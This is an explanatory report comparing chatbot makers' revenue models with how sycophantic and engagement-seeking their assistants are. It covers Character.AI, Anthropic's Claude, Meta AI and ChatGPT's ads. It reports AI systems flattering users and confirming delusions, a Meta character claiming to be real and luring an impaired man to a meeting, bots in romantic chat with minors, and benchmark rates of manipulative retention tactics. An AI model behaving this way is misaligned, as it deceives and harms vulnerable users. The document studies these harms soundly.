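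The ban's effect on usage is hard to isolate. Sacra put Character.AI at 20 million monthly users in a profile from around the time of the ban, and by October 2026 the company had about 12 million. *CharacterAI намерена продать на аукционе чаты* (2026) reports that documents from the company's bankruptcy list more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belong to minors. If minors also made up a tenth of monthly users, the ban would have removed about 2 million people and left 18 million. The ban therefore probably explains only part of the fall, unless many teenagers had claimed to be adults or had been much more active than other users.

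The remaining users had reasons to leave besides the ads. In May 2026, 404 Media found them angry about the ads but also about usage limits, stricter safeguards and a smaller choice of models. Users who left because of the limits wanted to talk more than the company allowed.

Subscription revenue, by contrast, rose. It had at times been below $1 million a month, but it peaked at $2.8 million in August 2026, nine months after the ban. The ban didn't necessarily cause the increase, since the company was also adding paid features and may have persuaded more adults to subscribe. But losing its youngest users evidently didn't stop revenue from growing, perhaps because few of them had been paying.

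### Conversations that cost more than they earned

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In August, it had earned $5.3 million ($2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads), according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*. It spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, or about $7 million a month. That was roughly half its monthly bill in 2024, because it had moved to cheaper, openly available models and simplified them. It was still losing $8–9 million a month.

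Finance.ua reports that users spend an average of two hours a day on the app, probably counting only the days they open it. For each monthly user, Character.AI earned about 44 cents in August and spent about 58 cents on computing. It would therefore have saved money if a typical user had talked less, unless talking less also made them less likely to subscribe.

The ads covered about 36% of the computing bill. At the full price of $9.99, $2.8 million a month would come from about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of users. For the ads to have paid for free users' conversations, the average subscriber would have needed about 75 times as much computing as the average free user. Subscribers may well be heavier users, but a gap that large is unlikely. Some of the bill also probably went on adapting models, which costs the same however long people talk, so one extra message cost less than these averages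 suggest.

Even so, ads did not clearly give Character.AI a reason to prolong conversations. The company limited usage while it was adding ads, which is the opposite of what the business-model hypothesis predicts. It might have behaved differently if its ads had sold for three times as much.

Besides its computing costs, Character.AI faced legal claims that were discouraging investors. The company approached 28 potential partners, but only one made an offer, which proved unworkable. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" for the company's difficulties and warned that the platform would close if nobody bought it.

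A coalition of 42 state attorneys general objected to the planned sale because it included users' chat histories. In some of these, people had told characters posing as therapists about eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Ta Nea reported that the proposed terms would have allowed the buyer to resell the records without telling anyone. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said that it would not transfer any accounts or data of under-18s.

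Smirks and Pangs, a new company backed by the venture fund Octave, won the bidding. It offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and business, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Disney bid $20 million for a technology licence. Both sales needed a bankruptcy judge's approval, and the judge was due to hear the matter on 7 and 8 December.

### Federal and state rules

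In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta, Instagram, Alphabet, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure harm, especially to children. The question about money covers subscriptions as well as ads. The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing any company, so the inquiry cannot itself lead to a fine. An earlier study of this kind, on social media and video services, took almost four years to produce a report.

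California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal messages. When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. The final law therefore regulates disclosure and crisis response more than engagement-seeking.

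Further rules in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *CharacterAI намерена продать на аукционе чаты*. Character.AI expected to complete its sale around 31 December, so the new owner would have to comply with them almost from its first day.

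## Claude compared with rival assistants on flattery and retention tactics

Anthropic publicly ruled out ads for Claude while Character.AI was adding them alongside its subscriptions. If the business-model hypothesis is right, Claude should flatter users less and do less to retain them than assistants from companies that depend on advertising. ChatGPT had no ads before 2026 either, so until then it should have done about as well as Claude on both counts.

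### The promise to keep Claude free of ads

On 4 February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside a conversation, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that the user did not ask for. The company argued that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and that an appreciable portion of conversations with Claude are sensitive or deeply personal. It gave the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads only has to help find the cause, whereas a company that sells ads may also gain if the conversation leads to a purchase, and the user can't tell whether a recommendation is meant to help or to sell.

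Anthropic also said that it was still learning how the goals set for models translate into specific behaviour, so an ad-based system could have unpredictable results. The GPT-4o update supports this, since OpenAI did not foresee the combined effect of its new reward signals. But that failure happened without ads, and the same uncertainty applies to any commercial goal, including subscription renewals.

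Four days later, Anthropic repeated the message in Super Bowl commercials. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent millions of dollars on satirical spots with the headlines "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation". All carried the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Muse by Clios' *You Won't Find Ads In Claude AI, Says Anthropic's Big Game Ad* describes two of them. In one, a man doing pull-ups wants a six-pack quickly, and his AI recommends insoles that make short men taller. In the other, a man asks how to communicate better with his mother, and the advice turns into a pitch for a site where younger men can meet older women.

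According to PPC Land, Sam Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest" because OpenAI had promised never to run ads like the ones it depicted, and said that Anthropic served "an expensive product to rich people". His first objection is a fair criticism of the commercials, which show sponsors changing the advice, but it doesn't address Anthropic's written argument, which also covers ads kept separate from the answers.

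Anthropic left room for some exceptions to its no-ads policy. It wants Claude to help people compare products and to make purchases and bookings for them, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. It conceded that ads people choose to see might avoid some of its concerns, and said it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the policy. Shirley Marschall, an advertising technology expert quoted in Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*, expects companies to offer to pay for a place in Claude's recommendations. Such payments could bias Claude's advice, but if they depended on sales, they would give Anthropic little reason to make conversations longer.

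Anthropic's commitment against advertising still held in late 2026. The company filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no ad tier or sponsored answers in the filing. Digiday reported that Anthropic remained officially against ads after it went public. But Netflix and Snap also resisted advertising before adopting it, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with some of that spending running to 2045.

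New shareholders will have little power to demand ads. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an independent trust has general authority to choose a majority of the directors. A company owned by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and have large advertising businesses, but according to the filing, Anthropic's strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. The greater risk to the promise not to run ads is that Anthropic's own directors come to want the ad revenue.

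### Who pays for Claude

Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, with $13.1 billion (80%) from customers who pay by usage and the other 20% from subscriptions. Businesses buy subscriptions too, so consumers probably account for less than a fifth of revenue. In June 2026, before these figures became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated that enterprise customers supplied 80% of revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, and that the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

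Many of these buyers have good reason to dislike sycophancy. If Claude praises a firm's flawed plan for a piece of software, the firm finds out when the code fails. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that the same family of models powers the chatbot and the coding agent, so people who chat with Claude may also benefit from these buyers' dislike of flattery. If a more flattering Claude raised subscription revenue by 5% but drove away 2% of metered business, Anthropic would gain about $160 million and lose about $260 million, based on the first-half figures. A company that earned most of its money from consumers could profit from the same change.

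Metered billing rewards heavier use, as advertising does, so in this respect most of Anthropic's income is more like ad revenue than subscription revenue. Most customers want to keep their bills down, but a company that runs a companion app may welcome a higher bill if attached users pay the app more. OpenAI faced this problem in 2020, when Replika ran on its model.

Anthropic's consumer business is small. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Google's Gemini. But Claude has a free tier, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that free users "may never convert to paid plans". The company therefore has the same reason as OpenAI to bring free users back until they subscribe, although much less of its revenue depends on doing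 so.

### What Anthropic found in Claude's conversations

Claude has flattered people in private conversations even though it has business customers. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations to see how often Claude might weaken users' own judgement. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was largely studying its own product, though two co-authors came from outside.

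The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript often doesn't show what someone did afterwards, so the ratings mostly describe the potential for such harm. Someone who asks Claude to draft a letter would be disempowered if it misstated their position on something they cared about and they sent it anyway, but not merely because Claude wrote it.

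The most common severe problem, found in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the sample), was that Claude could seriously distort the user's beliefs about reality. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The potential for harm was concentrated in conversations about subjects such as relationships and health, where Claude's role is closest to a companion's.

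In some of these conversations, Claude validated elaborate stories of persecution or claims to a grand spiritual identity, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In others, it called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Some users had it write their romantic messages word for word and say how many hours to wait before sending them, then came straight back for the next one. These conversations could run to more than 100 exchanges. Some people later regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me".

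Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A reward model they tested also sometimes favoured the more disempowering reply, even though its developers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. A company without ads can therefore face the same problem that OpenAI had with its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The findings on ratings do not prove that users wanted to be misled, since people may give more thumbs-up in personal conversations or may like having someone else decide.

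Among conversations that users had rated, the share with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The timing matched the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers could not tell whether the new models were responsible. A change in who gives feedback could produce the same trend. Suppose 5% of personal conversations and 0.5% of all others have the problem. If personal conversations grew from 10% to 20% of those rated, the overall rate would rise from 0.95% to 1.4% without any change in Claude. (These figures are invented.)

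Anthropic published findings that reflect badly on Claude, which is some reason to trust them. But it controlled access to the conversations, so outsiders can't easily check how its tools classified them. The results also don't show whether Claude is better than ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated the share of users who show heightened attachment in a given week, at 0.15%, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked for different things.

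### How the makers compare

*DarkBench*, an outside test by Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), gives a more direct comparison. The researchers wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour, sent them to 14 models from five companies, and had three AI models judge the replies. The "user retention" category covers attempts to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Sycophancy means any dishonesty, even slight, that reinforces the user's existing views.

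The table averages the published rates for each maker's models. A lower figure is better.

| Maker | Models | Maker's main revenue at the time | "User retention" | Sycophancy | All six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | Business customers and subscriptions | 64% | 3% | 33% |
| Mistral | 2 | Business customers | 79% | 28% | 58% |
| OpenAI | 4 | Subscriptions and business customers | 80% | 15% | 53% |
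| Google | 3 | Advertising | 84% | 12% | 52% |
| Meta | 1 | Advertising | 97% | 24% | 61% |

The makers without ads did better on "user retention", as the business-model hypothesis predicts, but with only five companies, this is weak evidence. If the ranking were random, the two ad-funded makers would still take the bottom two places one time in ten. Meta's result also rests on a single model, Llama 3 70B, and Google scored only 4 points worse than OpenAI.

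Sycophancy does not follow the same pattern. Averaged by model, the sycophancy rate is 13% for makers without ads and 15% for the others, but Anthropic's very low rate accounts for the difference. Without Anthropic, the ad-free average rises to 19%. Google's models were less sycophantic than OpenAI's, and Mistral's were the most sycophantic of all.

Kran and colleagues suggest that the differences reflect each company's values, policies and attitude to safety, and they note Anthropic's public emphasis on safety. That emphasis could explain Anthropic's results just as well as its source of revenue could. A company whose founders care about manipulation may both train its models against it and refuse to sell ads, in which case the lack of ads would not be the reason the models behave well. Anthropic had also been researching sycophancy since 2022, so it may have known better than its rivals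 how to reduce it.

The "user retention" scores also varied widely among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the behaviour in 41% of replies and Claude 3 Opus in 84%, the same rate as GPT-4o. GPT-4 scored 65%, so it was a better choice than Claude 3 Opus for a customer who wanted to avoid false friendliness. The 43-point range among Anthropic's models is larger than the 33-point gap between the averages for Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic earned money in much the same way from all four models, so something else, probably differences in training, must account for most of the range.

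The researchers based their categories mainly on the incentives of chatbots sold by subscription, so they expected a company without ads to have reasons to make its chatbot act like a friend. Every model in the test acted like a friend in at least 41% of replies, but the test did not measure whether this led anyone to stay longer or renew a subscription.

The study also used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it. The researchers tested the models without the companies' system prompts, which can change how a chatbot behaves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the three judges, each from a different company. This mix limits any favouritism but doesn't rule it out, and the Gemini judge was more lenient towards Google's models when scoring bias towards their maker's products.

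All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may rank differently. But the gap between Mistral's two models in Cheng and colleagues' later comparison also suggests that a maker's revenue explains little of how sycophantic its models are.

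## Meta AI, an assistant funded by advertising

Meta's chatbots are the natural comparison for Claude and pre-2026 ChatGPT because almost all of Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 again came from advertising (ABC Color, *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses*, 2026). The business-model hypothesis predicts that Meta's chatbots behave worse than the other two.

### A chatbot inside social networks

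Meta AI is a general assistant that people can use in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, on Meta's smart glasses or in a separate app. Meta also offers AI characters, made by the company or by users, and people chat with them in the same inbox where they message friends. In October 2025, Meta (2025) said that more than 1 billion people used Meta AI every month. That figure can't be compared directly with ChatGPT's weekly users, because it includes people who ask only one question a month in an app they already had open. The assistant ran on Meta's openly available Llama models until April 2026, when the company introduced a new model, Muse Spark.

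Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September, up 3%. The number of ads shown rose by 10% and the average price of an ad by 14%. Meta therefore showed about 7% more ads per daily user, either because people spent longer on its apps or because Meta showed them more ads in the same time. The company credited its AI investments with raising ad revenue, partly through "stronger engagement", but it was describing its core business as a whole and gave no figure for chatbots.

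Meta has also begun to charge for AI. The Tech Portal's *Meta plans first paid 'Meta AI subscription' tiers* (2026) reported in May that the company would test two plans, at $7.99 and $19.99 a month, in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. Subscribers would get longer reasoning and more images and video, while the basic assistant would stay free. According to Social Media Today's *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features*, Meta was gradually rolling the plans out by July, and owners of its glasses needed the more expensive plan for unlimited use of a feature that amplifies the voice of the person they are talking to. The Decoder's *Meta One* describes the plans as an attempt to depend less on ads. They do not yet bring in enough money to change Meta's reliance on advertising.

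### How a chat helps to sell ads

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads it shows them. According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, the company records the user's prompts, the AI's replies, any actions the user requested and any feedback they gave, as well as what other people tell the AI about that user.

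Meta infers people's interests from their text and voice chats with Meta AI. In the company's example, Meta may mark someone who chats about hiking as interested in hiking, just as if they had liked a page about it. Meta adds that interest to the likes, posts and follows it already uses, and the person may start to see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots.

Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. The promise covers only ads, so its wording would allow a conversation about dieting to influence which videos appear in someone's feed. Meta also does not carry WhatsApp users' AI chats over to its other apps unless those users have linked their accounts.

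The company said it was starting in "most regions", and TechCrunch reported at the time that the exceptions were the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, people who use Meta AI cannot keep their chats out of the system. One of Meta's managers told Bloomberg that there was no opt-out. Meta says only that people can use the feed and ad settings to "adjust" what they see, although Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations* describes these settings as a way to opt out.

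This arrangement gives Meta less reason to prolong conversations than ads inside the chat would. Once Meta knows that someone hikes, it learns very little from their fiftieth message about hiking. Time spent chatting may also replace time spent scrolling past ads. Meta's third-quarter revenue comes to about 19 cents a day for each daily user. Suppose a user spends an hour a day on Meta's apps and replaces ten minutes of scrolling with a chat of ten messages, each costing Meta 1 cent to answer. Meta loses about 3 cents of ad revenue and spends 10 cents on computing. If the chat made that user's ads 1% more valuable, Meta would need about 68 days to recover the 13 cents. All of these figures except the revenue per user are invented or derived from invented ones. On these figures, Meta should want many people to have short conversations about things they might buy.

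That could change, because the revised privacy policy also allows personalised ads within Meta's AI products. In April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that he saw a large opportunity to show ads or product recommendations in Meta AI, but that the company would first spend at least a year attracting more users and deepening their engagement. An ad-funded company can therefore want long conversations well before it sells ads in them.

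### What Meta's rules allowed

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to describe a child as attractive, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

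Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed these passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced its policies inconsistently. Reviewers in so many departments probably let the mistake through because they were thinking mainly about other risks or had grown used to permissive rules.

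The document doesn't show how often Meta's chatbots did what its rules permitted. But in April 2025, before the document became public, the Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but then made such conversations harder to start.

Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said that Zuckerberg had scolded product managers in 2024 for introducing companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the bots boring. Employees told the Journal he had said that he missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and did not intend to miss out again. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Advertising does not come up in any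 of these reported remarks. The remark about Snapchat and TikTok expresses a fear of losing users to rivals. A subscription company could share that fear, although Meta loses ad revenue whenever its users move elsewhere.

Reuters also reported the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey whose thinking had been impaired since a stroke. In March 2025 he chatted on Facebook Messenger with a Meta character called "Big sis Billie", which flirted with him, insisted that it was real and gave him an address in New York where they could meet. He fell on his way there and died three days later. His first message to the character had been a single letter, possibly typed by mistake. Unlike Replika users, who download that app to find a companion, people can come across Meta's characters in an app they already use to talk to their families.

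Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, gave Reuters an explanation close to the business-model hypothesis. She compared the companions to social media, where companies had long encouraged use to sell more ads, and said the best way to sustain use was to exploit people's wish to be seen and affirmed. Her point about sustaining use applies just as well to a company that needs subscribers to renew, and she was speaking of the AI industry in general as well as Meta.

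### Bots that write first

Meta also worked on chatbots that message people without being asked. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines from Alignerr, a contractor helping to train characters built with Meta's AI Studio, which lets users make their own chatbots. In the project, called Omni, bots sent follow-up messages that referred to earlier conversations. For example, a character devoted to film music might ask whether the user had found any new soundtracks. According to the guidelines, the project's aims included being useful and improving user retention.

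A bot could send a follow-up message only within 14 days of a conversation that the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages in that time. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the bot was not to send another. Meta said the messages let people keep exploring topics that interested them.

Companies that aren't funded by advertising also seek engagement in this way. All five companion apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues nudged absent users to return. Meta limited its bots to one unanswered message, which was more restrained than a companion bot begging someone to stay. However, a bot's message in Messenger or Instagram arrives among messages from real friends, an advantage that Replika's notifications lack.

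Zuckerberg has defended AI companionship as an answer to loneliness. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, he said the average American had fewer than three friends but wanted perhaps 15. He thought AI probably wouldn't replace in-person friendships, and he expected the stigma of having an AI friend to fade. If he is right that people want more friends than they have, companions could do some good. But a company that wants to relieve loneliness should measure whether its users become less lonely, and the aim in the Omni guidelines was to get users to return.

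### Investigations and changes for teenagers

The Reuters report set off several investigations. The day after it appeared, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta and asked for earlier drafts of the rules and the names of the people who had approved them. Within days, the Texas attorney general began investigating whether Meta AI Studio and Character.AI presented chatbots as mental health services. Meta replied that it clearly labelled its AIs and told people that the AIs were not licensed professionals. The company later received one of the FTC's orders in September and the state attorneys general's letter in December.

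At the end of August 2025, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. In October it announced that parents would be able to turn off private chats with characters.

Meta went further in January 2026. *Meta Platforms Pauses Teen AI Characters Before Trial, Q3 Revenue Up 26%* reported that the company would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide in the coming weeks, ahead of a Los Angeles trial over alleged harm to minors from its apps. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat two months earlier, so a company funded by ads and one funded by both ads and subscriptions each restricted minors' access to similar products when the legal risk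 grew.

Meta's settlement of August 2026, sometimes mentioned alongside these events, concerned social media. The company agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to about $18.59 billion to resolve claims over teenagers' mental health. It must also keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026). The settlement is not evidence of how Meta's chatbots behave, though it may make the company more careful with them. Meta also warned investors that more trials over young users were due in the United States in the coming months.

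### Whether Meta's models flatter more

Meta's models have had mixed results in tests. In *DarkBench*, Llama 3 70B gave Meta the worst "user retention" score of any maker, but Mistral's models were more sycophantic than Meta's. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, Llama models favoured users, but so did every other model.

Meta's models did worse on a later benchmark, HumaneBench, which TechCrunch reported on in November 2025. A group called Building Humane Technology gave popular models 800 realistic scenarios and scored how well their replies protected users' well-being. Without special instructions, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 had the lowest average scores and OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest. This fits the business-model hypothesis, but the score combines several principles, such as honesty and respect for privacy, and does not measure flattery or clinging separately. Nearly all the models,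 including those from companies without ads, encouraged users who showed signs of unhealthy use to keep talking.

All these tests used Llama models on their own. Meta AI adds instructions, memory and product features, and since April 2026 it has run on a different model. Meta also gave the Llama models away, and it earns nothing from the time people spend in other developers' apps that use them. A Llama model's friendly manner may therefore come from how Meta trained it for general use.

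An episode in April 2025 suggests one way that could happen. Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to the voting site LM Arena, where it ranked second. Meta had tuned this version to appeal to voters, and its replies in published examples were long, chatty and full of emojis. When LM Arena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd. Meta seems to have wanted a good ranking to impress developers and rivals, much as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4o on users' choices. The prospect of selling ads in chats doesn't explain either case well.

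### Advertising and Meta's other differences

Meta differs from Anthropic and OpenAI in too many ways for a simple comparison to isolate the effect of ads. Facebook and Instagram accept people from the age of 13, so Meta's rules on romantic chat were far more dangerous than the same rules would have been in a product for businesses. But Character.AI also attracted teenagers, and Sewell Setzer died before Character.AI carried any ads. Chatbot companies can therefore expose minors to romantic chat without advertising, although advertising gave Meta a reason to want a young audience.

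Meta's leadership is another influence. If the employees' accounts are accurate, Zuckerberg personally pushed for less cautious companions, and because he controls the company, neither shareholders nor colleagues could easily overrule him. A different chief executive might have run the same ad business with stricter rules. But advertising may also have shaped the company's culture, since a company that has competed for attention for two decades probably promotes people who are good at winning it.

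Zuckerberg told investors about a plan to build an audience for future advertisers, so the argument that a company was already doing this is stronger for Meta than for OpenAI. But he also named paid subscriptions as a likely source of income, and increasing engagement would have made sense with either source.

The regional limits on Meta's data policy offer a better test. If researchers had Meta's records, they could compare how conversations changed after December 2025 in countries where chats help to sell ads and in the European Union and United Kingdom, where at first they did not. Suppose the average conversation grew from 8 messages to 10 in the first group and from 8 to 9.5 in the second. Only the extra half-message could be due to the policy. Even if both groups grew equally, advertising could still have an effect, because Meta may use the same model everywhere, and a model designed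 to serve advertisers would affect Europeans too.

Meta also has an assistant that is funded differently, which allows a comparison within one company. Muse, a personal agent launched on 8 September 2026, shops, books appointments and deals with email. It shares its name with Meta's new models but is a separate product from Meta AI. According to Digiday's *Future of Marketing Briefing*, Muse carries no ads, and Meta says it doesn't share people's conversations with its ad systems. Heavy users pay $20 or $100 a month, and Zuckerberg wants merchants to pay a small fee when Muse helps someone buy something.

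Muse and Meta AI have the same owner and chief executive but different sources of revenue, so comparing them would reveal more about the effects of advertising than comparing Meta with Anthropic. Researchers could, for instance, say goodbye to each of them several hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. The comparison would still be imperfect because Muse is only for adults, as Denar.mk's *„Meta“ го претстави „AI“ асистентот „Muse“ за лични задачи* notes, and people mostly use it to get something done.

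Meta judges Muse partly by how often people return. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up by late October, and Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of them used it every day, according to Inc. Russia. Users can give their agent a name and an avatar, which may make it feel more like a companion. Muse has no ads, but it still has some of the features and targets that critics associate with advertising.

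A transaction fee creates a different conflict of interest. Meta would earn money when Muse completes a purchase, so the fee would give it no direct reason to keep anyone talking, but could give it a reason to make Muse encourage spending. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse eventually to earn more per person than Meta's existing apps, which earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user. At a hypothetical 2% fee, someone would have to spend $15,000 a year through Muse for Meta to earn $300. Few people are likely to spend that much, so Meta would need many subscribers or some other source of income. Digiday points out that Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads all began without ads.

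## The introduction of ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, starting in one country and on two of ChatGPT's tiers. Researchers can therefore compare the same chatbot before and after ads, which avoids many of the differences that confound a comparison between Meta and Anthropic.

### From "last resort" to 89 countries

Sam Altman used to dislike the idea of ads in ChatGPT. Digiday's *From hatred to hiring* (2025) reports that he called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" at Harvard in May 2024, and that he described advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI. Forbes India's *OpenAI's ad turn* reports that he said he would rather people paid directly, and that he thought ads could set a company's incentives against those of its users, a concern close to the business-model hypothesis.

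The company soon softened its position. In December 2024 Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had "no active plans to pursue advertising" but was open to new sources of revenue. In internal documents that leaked in April 2025, OpenAI forecast $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026 and $25 billion by 2029. Digiday takes the phrase to mean advertising. In May, OpenAI recruited Fidji Simo, who had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, to run its applications.

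The forecast leaked in the same month that OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A defender of the business-model hypothesis can therefore argue that the company already hoped to profit from its free users when it chose that version. The forecast is better evidence than the hiring of former Meta employees, which became public six months later. But it shows only a possible motive, because no account of the update connects the choice to the forecast.

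OpenAI also delayed ads when competition grew. Altman's "code red" directive of 2 December 2025 paused all work on advertising, according to PPC Land. OpenAI announced its ads and the principles behind them on 16 January 2026 and began testing the ads in the United States on 9 February. Advertisers had to commit at least $200,000 and paid $60 per thousand views.

| Date in 2026 | Where ads started | Total countries |
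|---|---|---|
| 9 February | United States | 1 |
| 16–17 April | Canada, Australia, New Zealand | 4 |
| By 11 August | United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea | 9 |
| Late August | 31 European countries | about 40 |
| September | Further countries | 63 |
| 21 October | 26 more, including 14 in Latin America | 89 |

The April dates come from The Keyword, and the August dates from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) and *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). For October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* gives a total of 89 countries, while The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83. The Information also reports 63 countries in September, and 26 more makes 89, so 83 is probably an error.

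Ad revenue grew quickly from a small base, reaching an annual rate of $100 million within six weeks of launch. OpenAI announced a rate of $1 billion on 31 August in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had run a campaign, but New Street Research estimated that only about 60,000 were active early that month, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. Many advertisers had evidently stopped, at least for a while.

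A rate of $1 billion a year is about $1 for each weekly user, less than the price of two days of a Plus subscription. It is small compared with the company's spending. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI was on course to use $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027. About ten months after the launch, the company was still adding ways to sell ads. It announced in *ChatGPT Ads increases its market presence in 44 countries* that it had made Aleph its exclusive reseller for advertisers in those countries.

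### How OpenAI chooses an ad

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* explains the ad system that OpenAI's engineers described in October 2026. While ChatGPT writes an answer, a separate language model called the orchestrator turns the conversation into search queries. The system converts each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can find relevant ads even if their wording differs from the query's. It discards ads that break a policy, target other locations or have used up their budget. It then estimates how well each remaining ad fits the conversation and how likely the user is to click or buy.

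An auction decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. A final check may still reject the winning ad as unsuitable for the conversation, and an ad that arrives too late doesn't appear. The system also writes a short introduction that explains how the ad relates to the discussion.

OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls this a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a simple version, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by its relevance. Suppose one shoe company bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins. It pays just enough to match its rival, which is 2.0 / 0.8 = $2.50. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, advertisers have less reason to bid below what a click is worth to them. (The figures are invented, and OpenAI has not disclosed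 how much weight it gives relevance.)

The orchestrator considers the whole conversation, since someone training for a race may mention shoes only after several messages. If the user allows personalised ads, it can also draw on past chats. In AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You*, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, said that someone who discussed hiking in Yosemite, for example, might see an ad for discounted hiking shoes a few days later while asking for help with a work email.

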